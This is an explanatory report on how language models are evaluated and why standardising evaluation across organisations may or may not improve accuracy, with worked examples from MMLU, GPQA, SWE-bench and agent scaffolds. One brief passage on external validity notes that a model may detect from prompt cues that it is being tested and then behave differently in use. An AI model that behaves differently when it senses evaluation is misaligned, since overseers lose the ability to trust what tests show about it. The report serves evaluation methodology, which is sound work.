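# Standardising the evaluation of large language models across organisations, and whether it raises evaluation quality

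## How language models are evaluated, and what makes an evaluation good

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write software or hold a conversation. People cannot tell what a model is able to do by reading its code, so they test it. An evaluation tests a model by giving it a set of tasks and scoring its answers according to a rule. A benchmark is a fixed, named evaluation intended for comparing many models. Companies, government institutes, non-profit organisations and universities run these tests, and often publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Standardisation means getting them to do some part of this work the same way. It is easier to see whether their scores match than whether the scores have become more accurate and useful.

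### One question, from prompt to score

GPQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote for researchers at New York University. Evaluators often use a subset, GPQA Diamond, which contains 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. One question is which of four energy gaps would let a physicist tell apart two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Short-lived states have uncertain energies. The uncertainty here is a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger.

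A harness is the software that sends a benchmark's items (its questions or tasks) to a model, collects the answers and scores them. Inspect, a harness from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has three parts, according to UK AISI's *Tutorial*: a dataset holds the items and correct answers, a solver adds instructions to each question and gets an answer from the model, and a scorer marks it. Inspect and EvalScope, another harness, use the same questions and answer key for the GPQA benchmark but give the model slightly different tests. The sample prompt in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for the Inspect version, tells the model to reply with only a letter from A to D, although the task also has a setting for written-out reasoning that is on by default. EvalScope's prompt asks the model to think step by step first and give the letter on the last line, and it lists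 the wrong options in a different order.

A grader, which can be a program, a person or a model, turns each text reply into a mark. For multiple-choice questions, a short matching rule is enough. It finds the letter after the word "ANSWER", compares it with the key and records 1 or 0. If the rule misses an oddly formatted letter, the model loses the mark for a question it answered correctly. In the set-up that the model developer Liquid AI describes in its *GPQA Diamond*, the program removes the model's reasoning before looking for the letter, using a matching rule from Artificial Analysis, a firm that publishes model comparisons. Free-text answers are harder to grade. One item in the UK AISI tutorial asks how to store passwords, and a model judges whether the reply is equivalent to the reference answer. By default, the judge is the same model that is taking the test. *A Conceptual Framework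 for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) advises against this because models tend to favour their own output.

The harness then repeats the process. Inspect Evals asks the model each question four times by default. Liquid AI asks five times, for 990 attempts in total, and reports the share answered correctly. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives a score of 91.4 ± 2.0 on GPQA Diamond for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The ± is the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.914 × 0.086 / 198) ≈ 0.02. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9 in the same table, a lead of about three questions, which is less than one standard error.

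An evaluation's protocol is all the choices made in running it, including wording, settings, number of attempts and scoring rules. Some are easy to overlook, such as which version of the model to run. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, since that seems to be the version Z.ai offers its users, and then reproduced Z.ai's own GPQA score to check that its setup worked properly.

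Evaluators also deliberately adjust prompts, settings and tools so that a model shows the ability they want to measure, which is called elicitation. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics benchmarks, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Which score is right depends on whether the evaluator wants to know what the model can do at its best or what it does without tuning. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), sensibly recommends always scoring every model the same way but allowing prompts to differ if the aim is to find out what each model is capable of. Evaluators should tune on one portion of the items (70–80% as a starting point) and report results only on the rest, to avoid fitting the prompt to the test.

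Longer tasks need a scaffold, the code around a model that gives it tools and lets it act in several steps as an agent. In a hacking exercise from the UK AISI tutorial, the scaffold gives the model a command line and Python, allows three tries at an answer, and stops the model after 30 messages. Changing either limit can change the score. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely reason is differences in instructions, scaffold and token budget (how much text the model may produce).

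### Who evaluates

Developers test their own models to decide what to fix, which safeguards to add and whether to release, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. They publish some of the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card. Government institutes test how capable and dangerous models are, including models from rival countries. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's website, reports that 11 jurisdictions have such a body. Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which tests AI agents, and SecureBio, which tests knowledge of biology, look for dangerous abilities, often shortly before a release. Any organisation that tests a model it did not develop is a third-party evaluator. Academics build many of the benchmarks and use the scores to compare methods and study where models fail. Commercial leaderboards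 such as Artificial Analysis run the same tests on many models so that customers can choose between them. A protocol that suits one of these purposes can be wrong for another, because a customer wants to know how a model behaves by default, while someone worried about bioweapons wants to know the worst it could do.

### Four ways for an evaluation to be good

Two scores are comparable if the difference between them reflects the models and not how they were tested. An evaluation is reproducible if another party who repeats it gets nearly the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and external validity is the degree to which a result holds in real use. Evaluators can check comparability and reproducibility by comparing scores, but this cannot establish validity, which depends on how the scores relate to models' actual abilities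 and their performance in real use.

Suppose an engineering firm tests whether a model can handle its calculations by using old questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest that students sit without a calculator. Every answer is a whole number, so marking is simple. With a fixed prompt, ten laboratories could run the test and report almost the same score, and a gap between two models would reflect a real difference in performance on that test. But contest setters choose numbers that work out neatly by hand. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that success on such problems would not predict performance on larger numbers, which models found hard. The firm's score would be reproducible and comparable, but it would not show whether the model can handle the firm's own calculations.

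External validity can also fail when the tasks are exactly right, because the model may still behave differently in use. For example, cues in the prompt may reveal to the model that it is being tested. The International Network asks evaluators to report this problem when they notice it.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. About half (53.4%) presented some evidence of construct validity, and that count was generous, since an argument that the design better captured what users want could qualify. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Still, a lot of papers would have to be miscoded for the true share using these statistical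 methods to be high.

Language models are hard to evaluate partly because qualities such as mathematical reasoning have no agreed unit. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because benchmarks measure these abstract qualities indirectly, without a definite metric.

### Three things people call a standard

A formal standard comes from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or its electrical counterpart, the IEC, whose members are national standards organisations. Committees draft the standard, and at least 75% of the members that vote must approve it, according to the foreword to ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994).

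Voluntary guidance does not need such a vote. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is a part, published a draft of such guidance on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as mainly for technical staff who test models. The International Network's guide builds on the draft.

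De facto standards are harnesses and benchmarks that are widely used without being formally required. CAISI, an American body, runs several of its tests on Inspect, a British harness. The Inspect version of GPQA is based on OpenAI's simple-evals scripts, and Liquid AI took its matching rule from Artificial Analysis. In these cases people copied code that worked, and committees had little to do with it.

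The labels are a little misleading, since ISO standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The kinds of standard differ in how they come about and in how carefully anyone considered whether they measure the right thing. De facto standards may well constrain developers the most, because a developer who wants a place on a popular leaderboard has to accept its protocol, including its flaws.

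### What goes into a score

Chemists and engineers met the same problem long before language models, and their way of splitting up a measurement carries over well:

score = true ability + shared error + the evaluator's own error + chance

Shared error affects everyone who follows the same procedure. It comes, for example, from a wrong answer in the key or from contamination, which is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. The evaluator's own error comes from what one organisation does differently, such as using a clumsy prompt, a faulty matching rule or a badly configured copy of the model. Chance is random variation, such as a model answering correctly on one try and wrongly on the next.

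The current edition of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) divides error into the same parts under other names. The bias of the measurement method is the shared error, the laboratory component of bias is the evaluator's own error, and random error is chance. The 1994 edition gives the example of a method for measuring sulfur in a compound that consistently fails to extract all the sulfur. Every laboratory that follows the method faithfully gets a reading that is too low, and the laboratories agree with each other.

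Now some invented numbers. A model's true ability is 60, and three evaluators test it. Chance is left out to keep the arithmetic clean.

| How the evaluators work | Reported scores | Gap between highest and lowest | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses its own procedure | 64, 54, 59 | 10 | 3.7 |
| All use a bad common procedure | 52, 52, 52 | 0 | 8 |
| All use a good common procedure | 58, 58, 58 | 0 | 2 |

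In the first row the scores average 59, so the shared error is −1 and the evaluators' own errors are +5, −5 and 0. In the other two rows, a common procedure removes the evaluators' own errors and leaves only the error of the procedure itself, −8 or −2. Adopting a standard makes the typical score more accurate only if its shared error is smaller than 3.7 points, the average amount by which the evaluators' scores were off before.

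In practice, readers see the reported scores but not the last column, and the bad procedure's scores look as impressive as the good one's. Telling the two apart requires an outside value to compare with. ISO allows several kinds of reference value, from theoretical to certified ones, and accepts the average of many measurements where nothing better exists. Laboratories can often buy a sample with a certified sulfur content, but no language model has a certified reasoning ability of 60. If evaluators used the average instead, the bad procedure's 52 would become the reference value, and the procedure would appear accurate.

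Disagreement between evaluators therefore has some value. IUPAC, the international chemists' union, notes that repeating a measurement reveals random error but not bias, and that a fixed error within one method becomes visible scatter when several methods are used. In the example, the three evaluators who disagree average 59, which is closer to the true score of 60 than the good common procedure's result. That is partly luck, since their errors fell on both sides of 60. But the 10-point spread would at least have shown a reader that something was wrong.

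People mostly want to rank models, and an error that lowers every model's score by 8 points leaves the ranking unchanged. An error that affects models unequally can change it. In a hypothetical case, a second model has a true ability of 55, and the bad procedure happens to suit it, lowering its score by only 2 points. It scores 53, the better model scores 52, and all three evaluators agree on the wrong winner. This seems plausible, given that one prompt made a 5–10% difference to GLM-5.2's score.

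Chance is the part that statistics handles best. NIST has fitted statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, to estimate how uncertain the scores are. But the ± 2.0 in CAISI's figure rests on treating the 198 questions as a random draw from a larger pool of possible questions. Everyone who uses GPQA Diamond uses the same questions, so if these happen to favour a model, every evaluator's score for it will be too high. Once a benchmark becomes standard, luck in the choice of questions becomes an error that all evaluators share, and more attempts per question won't reduce it.

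"True ability" is the least well-defined term in the formula, because it has meaning only once someone specifies which ability and under what conditions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) tries to estimate the abilities behind benchmark scores by combining many benchmarks. On results from a public leaderboard, existing techniques mostly measured model size. A version that accounted for size separately better predicted scores on benchmarks it had not been fitted to. This is encouraging, but the estimated ability still depends on the choice of statistical model. The worked example takes a true ability of 60 as given, but in practice most of the work is in estimating that number.

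### What organisations can standardise

Organisations can agree on common procedures, report formats, tests and standards for evaluators. A common procedure fixes how everyone runs a test, down to prompts and matching rules, and so reduces the evaluators' own errors. A common report format lets evaluators run the test their own way but has them all disclose the same details, so a reader can work out why scores of 64 and 54 differ. Common tests give everyone the same items, along with any faults in them. Standards for evaluators cover who does the testing and on what terms, including independence, access and time. NPR reported that SecureBio disclosed having four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, whereas AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

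## Why two organisations get different scores for the same model on the same test

Two organisations can test the same model on the same questions and publish scores 15 points apart without either making a mistake. Each has to choose a prompt, a scoring rule, a provider and much else, and these choices affect the score. Two cases show this clearly because researchers traced each gap to its source.

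### One model, two MMLU scores

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran a public ranking of open models. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 48.8% in the ranking on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, while Meta's own figure was about 63.7%. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the harness, the software that runs the test and scores the answers.

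Three versions of the test were in circulation. The Berkeley researchers who built MMLU had released their own code, which Meta adapted. Stanford had written another version for its harness, HELM, and the non-profit EleutherAI had written a third, which the leaderboard used. All three gave the model five solved examples before each question, but their prompts differed slightly. EleutherAI's left out the opening line naming the subject, which the other two included, and added the word "Choices" above the options.

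The three versions also turned the model's output into an answer in different ways. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Berkeley's code chose whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability. HELM took the most probable token from the whole vocabulary, so the model got no mark if that token was not one of those letters. EleutherAI's code calculated the probability of each complete answer, letter and text together, by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities. An evaluator could also divide this total by the number of tokens to avoid penalising long answers.

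An invented example shows how much this matters. The right answer to a multiple-choice question is B. The model gives the token "Zygote" a probability of 0.4, B 0.2, A 0.1, and the other two options much less. The text of option A is six tokens long and that of option B is ten, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.5.

| Scoring rule | What the rule compares | Answer | Mark |
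|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Letters only: A 0.1, B 0.2 | B | 1 |
| HELM | All tokens: "Zygote" 0.4, B 0.2 | "Zygote" | 0 |
| EleutherAI, total | Sum of logarithms: A −6.5, B −8.5 | A | 0 |
| EleutherAI, per token | Sum divided by length: A −0.92, B −0.78 | B | 1 |

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three versions. These are five of them, with scores in per cent:

| Model | Berkeley | HELM | EleutherAI |
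|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower on EleutherAI's version of the test than on the other two, while GPT-NeoX scored 7 points higher. Falcon 40B ranked first on EleutherAI's version and third on the others. Because EleutherAI's version used both a different prompt and a different scoring rule, the comparison can't separate their effects.

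EleutherAI's contributors then rewrote their MMLU code to match Berkeley's, and Hugging Face began re-running the leaderboard. That made the scores agree, but Hugging Face was unsure which method was best. Scoring only the four answer letters, as Berkeley's code does, limits the model to the right form of answer, which may help weak models too much. Developers of closed models also don't always reveal the probabilities this method needs. There is weak evidence that the letter-based scores were more informative. Berkeley's version separated the largest and smallest LLaMA models by 28.5 points, against 14.6 for EleutherAI's, and a better test of knowledge would probably show a larger gap.

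Even after one harness was fixed, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticised developers for still reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompts, citing a Google blog post about Gemini as an example.

Answer extraction can cause scoring errors even when the model writes out its answer. DROP is a reading test that often asks for a number. On one question, the model Mistral 7B correctly wrote "10" but then went on to write a made-up passage. Hugging Face's leaderboard compared the whole text with the answer key and marked it wrong. A user pointed this out in the discussion under Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) and suggested cutting the text off at the word "Passage". Hugging Face's staff replied that they had already found other faults in the DROP scoring.

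### One loss, two perplexities

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. The evaluator takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities. This total is the loss, L. Dividing the loss by the length of the text and raising e to the result gives the perplexity:

perplexity = e^(L / N)

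Perplexity can be calculated per token or per word. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, compared two common ways of calculating it on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A script from the developers of GPTQ, a method for compressing models, calculates it per token, while EleutherAI's harness reports it per word and per byte.

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
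|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

The loss is identical in both columns. Researchers often use perplexity to check whether compression has damaged a model. Someone who compresses Llama-2-7B, gets a perplexity of 8.79 from the harness and compares it with a published 5.47 would conclude that compression had badly damaged the model, when it might have done no harm.

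Both formulas are valid, but they suit different comparisons. We can calculate from the table that Llama-2-7B splits the text into about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT-6.7B into about 1.05. Llama's shorter tokens are easier to predict one at a time, so its perplexity is half of OPT's per token but 72% of OPT's per word. Counting words is fairer between these two models because the text has the same number of words for both. Counting tokens works well for comparing a compressed model with its original because both split the text in the same way.

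### Settings, providers and missing items

Most gaps have less simple explanations. An evaluator sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, and the maximum reply length. A reply that hits the limit may stop before it gets to the answer.

Evaluators also choose where the model runs. The same model may be available from its developer, from several cloud companies or as a download, each with different software. Verdent, which makes a coding agent, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 through several providers with the same scaffold. Its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found that scores differed by up to 1.2 percentage points. That is six of the benchmark's 500 tasks, a gap that could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that providers differ.

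In a more careful check, Batzner and colleagues re-ran three older models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their scores with HELM's item by item. This revealed details that average scores alone would not have shown. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the item scores matched, which is consistent with random sampling. On a reasoning benchmark, HELM's stored replies from the model Pythia were empty and so scored zero, while the new run produced real replies with low scores. The likely cause was a fault in how HELM had served the model. On a test of matching product listings, the two runs had drawn different items from the same dataset using the same procedure, because a change in the data software had reordered the rows.

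Outsiders usually can't make such checks. Batzner and colleagues collect published results in a common format, and 98% of the entries they had collected did not identify the provider.

### Scaffolds

For agents, the scaffold can affect the score more than any of the factors above. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks in which an agent must reproduce the results of a scientific paper. Batzner and colleagues list scores for two Claude models in two scaffolds, the benchmark's own CORE-Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code, with the number of tasks solved in brackets.

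| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% (23) | 42.2% (19) |
| Claude Code | 42.2% (19) | 77.8% (35) |

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised the newer model's score by 36 points and lowered the older one's by 9. An evaluator who used CORE-Agent would conclude that Anthropic's newer model was worse at this work, while one who used Claude Code would conclude that it was far better. The older model lost four tasks, which is less than one standard error, so its drop may be due to chance. The newer model gained 16 tasks, or almost four standard errors. The two effects are about three standard errors apart, which supports the claim that the scaffold's effect depends on the model, even if the older model's drop was chance.

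A model doesn't always score highest in its own developer's scaffold. On CocoaBench, another agent benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.0% in OpenClaw, a scaffold that also runs other companies' models, and 25.5% in Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% in both OpenClaw and OpenAI's own Codex, but running it in Codex cost about a third less. Using one scaffold for every model makes scores easier to compare, but they may partly reflect how well each model suits that scaffold.

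### Attempts, and developers' changes to their own tests

Extra attempts can reduce the random variation in a score or raise the score itself, depending on how the evaluator counts them. Suppose a model always solves 120 of 200 tasks, never solves 40, and solves each of the remaining 40 half the time. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 70%. If the evaluator runs the test 25 times and averages the results, the expected score is still 70%, but the result varies less by chance. If the evaluator allows three attempts per task and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the expected score rises to 77.5%.

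Some systems make many attempts and then choose one to submit, so their scores measure the selection method as well as the model. The research group Stanford Scaling Intelligence built CodeMonkeys, which scored 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the group used its selection method to choose among fixes from the leading entries on the benchmark, the score rose to 66.2%, higher than any of those entries had scored alone.

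Developers have also changed how they run SWE-bench Verified from one release to the next. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran 489 of the 500 tasks and gave the model a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. The launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, showed the scores in a bar chart and left details of the scaffold to an appendix. For Claude 4, Anthropic ran all 500 tasks, dropped the planning tool and turned off extended reasoning. It averaged five runs for Opus 4.5, then turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.7 it went back to five runs, at maximum reasoning effort.

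Changing the number of runs affects only the noise in a score, but turning on reasoning can change the expected score. A chart of successive Claude models therefore reflects both improvements in the models and changes in how they were tested.

OpenAI was more consistent, using the same 477 tasks from o3-mini to GPT-5, but its scores covered a different set of tasks from Anthropic's. It has since stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* attributes this to models' exposure to the test items during training.

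Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers, but this probably has little effect on scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates the effect from another leaderboard's results, where GPT-5 Mini would have scored 59.8% rather than 59.9% without those tasks. The gap could reach 3.2 points if a model solved every other task and failed all 16, but 11 of the 16 had each been solved in at least one earlier run.

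The rest of Epoch AI's setup had a larger effect. In February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold, the environments in which the code runs, and the limits on how much text a model may use. When it re-tested important models, their scores rose significantly. The benchmark and the evaluator stayed the same, so this is fairly clean evidence that the setup matters, though the effects of the three changes are hard to separate because they were made together.

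The grader also affects the score. SWE-bench Verified grades a fix by running the project's own software tests. Epoch AI tells the model not to change these tests, because it might otherwise rename a function, update the tests to match, and fail despite making a sensible fix. Evaluators who leave out that instruction may get lower scores for the same model. When the grader is another language model, as in the UK AISI tutorial's question about passwords, the score also depends on which model is the judge and what instructions it gets.

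### When a gap is real

A gap between two scores may come from any of these causes or from chance alone. For 200 items and 70% accuracy, the standard error of one score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points.

When two runs are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4.6 points, √2 times that of a single run. By the usual 95% standard, a gap would have to exceed about 9 points to be statistically significant.

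That calculation assumes that each evaluator drew its own 200 items. Evaluators who run the same benchmark normally use the same items, so neither can get a harder set than the other. The only items that add to the difference are those that one run got right and the other got wrong. If b items went only the first evaluator's way and c only the second's, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

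where n is the number of items. Take the model that always solves 120 tasks, never solves 40 and solves the other 40 half the time. Two runs with the same protocol will disagree on about 20 tasks, so the standard error of the difference is √20 / 200, or about 2.2 points. That is less than half of 4.6. A gap of more than about 4.4 points would then be hard to put down to chance.

If two organisations give a model scores of 72% and 67% on the same 200 items, and the model is as consistent as the one in the example, the gap more likely comes from a difference in protocol than from noise. People usually blame noise because each score has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. To know for sure, the evaluators would have to publish their results item by item.

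### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

The statistics also depend on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been included.

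Asking each question more often helps with the first and much less with the second. For the model in the example, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Attempts per question | Accuracy on these 200 questions | Accuracy on questions like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

The last column barely changes because most of the uncertainty there comes from which 200 questions the benchmark happens to contain. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the wider class of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that this happened with some pairs of models on GPQA Diamond.

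To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues used a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields. In its simplest form it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the probability that a given language model answers a given question correctly, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If a is 1, the chance of success is 73% on a question of average difficulty (d = 0) and 27% on a hard one (d = 2). The model is "mixed" because it treats ability as a fixed number for each language model and difficulty as a random draw from a bell curve. The spread of that curve describes the wider class of questions. Averaging p over the whole curve gives generalized accuracy.

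They fitted such models to the results of 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard, which tests reasoning, and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. The usual standard error, with each question counted once, was too large for benchmark accuracy. It was valid for generalized accuracy, but the mixed model gave similar scores with narrower margins. The mixed model does require extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty curve. On simulated data, where the researchers knew the right answer, the method recovered generalized accuracy correctly.

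The analysis found that GPQA's difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. On two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83%, but their scores varied in different ways. In the part on reading tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but found some questions much harder than others. In the part on logical fallacies, they were less consistent when asked the same question again. Repeating questions would therefore do more to steady the logical fallacies score, while adding questions would do more to steady the table-reading score.

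None of this catches an evaluator's own errors. If a faulty matching rule lowers the score of every answer to a certain kind of question, a mixed-effects model fitted to that evaluator's data will overestimate the difficulty of those questions.

### Why more tasks do not remove a scaffold effect

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, extended this kind of model by adding a term for the scaffold. They applied it to 29,923 agent runs on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. Their measure of how reliably a benchmark ranks models runs from 0 to 1:

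reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. T is the variance from particular models doing well on particular tasks, S is the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and R/(t × s) towards zero but does not change S/s. The only ways to shrink S/s are to test in more scaffolds or to ask a narrower question.

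The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across the nine benchmarks. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised it by no more than about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. This implies that the scaffold term on that benchmark was more than five times as large as the lasting differences between models.

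Rankings of complete systems (a model plus its scaffold) were far more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore show reliably that one product beats another while providing little information about which underlying model is better.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds' rankings of the models would match, with results from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The order of the two Claude models flipped on CORE-Bench Hard even though rankings matched best there, so similar reversals may well be more common on the other benchmarks. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. The plausible range for Online-Mind2Web ran from almost 0 to 0.58.

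Spreading tasks over more benchmarks improved reliability more than adding tasks to one. With the same total number of tasks, the researchers projected that reliability would rise from 0.44 on a single benchmark to 0.75 across all nine.

### How often evaluators disagree

Usually only one organisation has published a score for a given model on a given test, so there is nothing to compare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had a single reporter and about 900 had more than one.

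The researchers counted scores as divergent if the highest and lowest differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores diverged in 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters, but in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric.

The threshold does not adjust for sampling noise. For the invented model above, two evaluators with identical protocols would cross it by chance about one time in 50 if they used the same 200 tasks, and about one time in four if they used different tasks or if the benchmark had only 45 tasks. The threshold also misses real differences, since a 3-point gap on a benchmark with thousands of items would count as agreement. The spread between the highest and lowest scores also tends to widen as more organisations report results.

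The 181 groups are not a random sample either. Each exists because several organisations chose to test the same model on the same benchmark and their results were included in the collection, which leans towards large, advanced models and English-language tests. Matching names across sources adds error. In a hand-checked sample, the researchers' software identified 77.4% of benchmark names and 86.7% of metric names correctly. Wrongly merging two tests would create a false disagreement, and failing to match two names would make a score look as if only one organisation had reported it.

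So 52% is a poor estimate of how often evaluators disagree in general, but large gaps are common where several organisations have published scores for the same thing. Independent checks are also scarcer for agent benchmarks than for safety benchmarks, even though agent scores are the ones that depend on the choice of scaffold. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of agent results, compared with 0.8% of safety results.

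## Common procedures and software for running tests

Laboratories can get different scores because each wrote its own test code, and several harnesses now let them all run the same code instead. These harnesses leave many choices to the person running the test. Two guidance documents, one from the US government and one from an international group of institutes, are meant to help evaluators make those choices in similar ways.

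### What a shared harness settles

Inspect, the LM Evaluation Harness and HELM are among the most widely used harnesses. Inspect is a toolkit that evaluators use to build their own tests. The LM Evaluation Harness, from EleutherAI, is a library of ready-made tests. It can score a model by the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, as well as by the text the model writes. For HELM, Stanford also publishes results, including models' answers to each item alongside the averages.

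An evaluator who adopts one of these harnesses accepts its developers' decisions about how to word the prompt, how many solved examples to include, how to find the answer in the reply and how to calculate the score. The software also handles routine tasks in which unnoticed errors can distort a result. If a connection drops halfway through a test, hastily written code might record the missing replies as wrong answers, while a good harness sends the requests again. The International Network recommends harnesses because they reduce such mistakes and make tests easier for others to repeat.

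Evaluators who use the same software still choose the provider, the temperature, how much the model may reason and, for agents, the scaffold. Two laboratories can therefore both truthfully report that they ran GPQA in Inspect even though one left written-out reasoning on and the other turned it off.

The same harness name can refer to different tests at different times. EleutherAI rewrote its version of MMLU after the dispute over LLaMA 65B's score, so a citation of "MMLU, LM Evaluation Harness" without a date or version could mean either test. The Network recommends giving evaluations version numbers like v1.0.0, where the first number changes with the design, the second with additions and adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. Under this scheme, the MMLU rewrite would have changed the first number, so readers would have known not to compare scores from before and after it.

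Shared code also spreads mistakes. Hugging Face's leaderboard used the faulty DROP scoring for every model. Once someone finds such a fault, one repair fixes it for everyone, whereas faults in private scripts have to be found and fixed separately. Until then, comparing scores will not reveal the fault, because the same code produced all of them.

### Repeating HELM's results

The HELM rerun by Batzner and colleagues is a good check on how much shared code helps in reproducing results, because HELM's recipes and Stanford's item-by-item results are public. The researchers converted Stanford's records and their own into one format, matched the items by content, and counted how often an item received the same score in both.

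The 92% match on WikiFact is roughly what chance would produce. The invented model that solves 40 of its 200 tasks half the time, and never varies on the rest, would get the same mark in two runs on about 90% of the tasks. Still, about one WikiFact item in twelve got a different mark in the second run. Comparing averages would hide most of these changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

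Pythia's empty replies are more worrying. They scored zero and the rerun scored only slightly higher, so the difference could have passed for normal variation between runs of a weak model. Someone had to look at the replies to suspect a serving fault.

The researchers could not calculate an agreement rate on the product-matching test because the two runs had no items in common. HELM's recipe specified how to draw the items, but listing the chosen items would have prevented the problem.

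Smaller disagreements remained after the researchers had accounted for these cases. They note that where nobody recorded how a model was served, comparing the records can reveal a mismatch but not its cause. The tests used single questions, single replies and no tools, which is close to the easiest case for a shared harness.

### Two guides to the remaining choices

NIST's draft AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, has three parts, which cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, implementing and running tests, and analysing and reporting results. NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that these benchmarks can't meet every objective. It also asked commenters which of the draft's practices were already established and which were only emerging.

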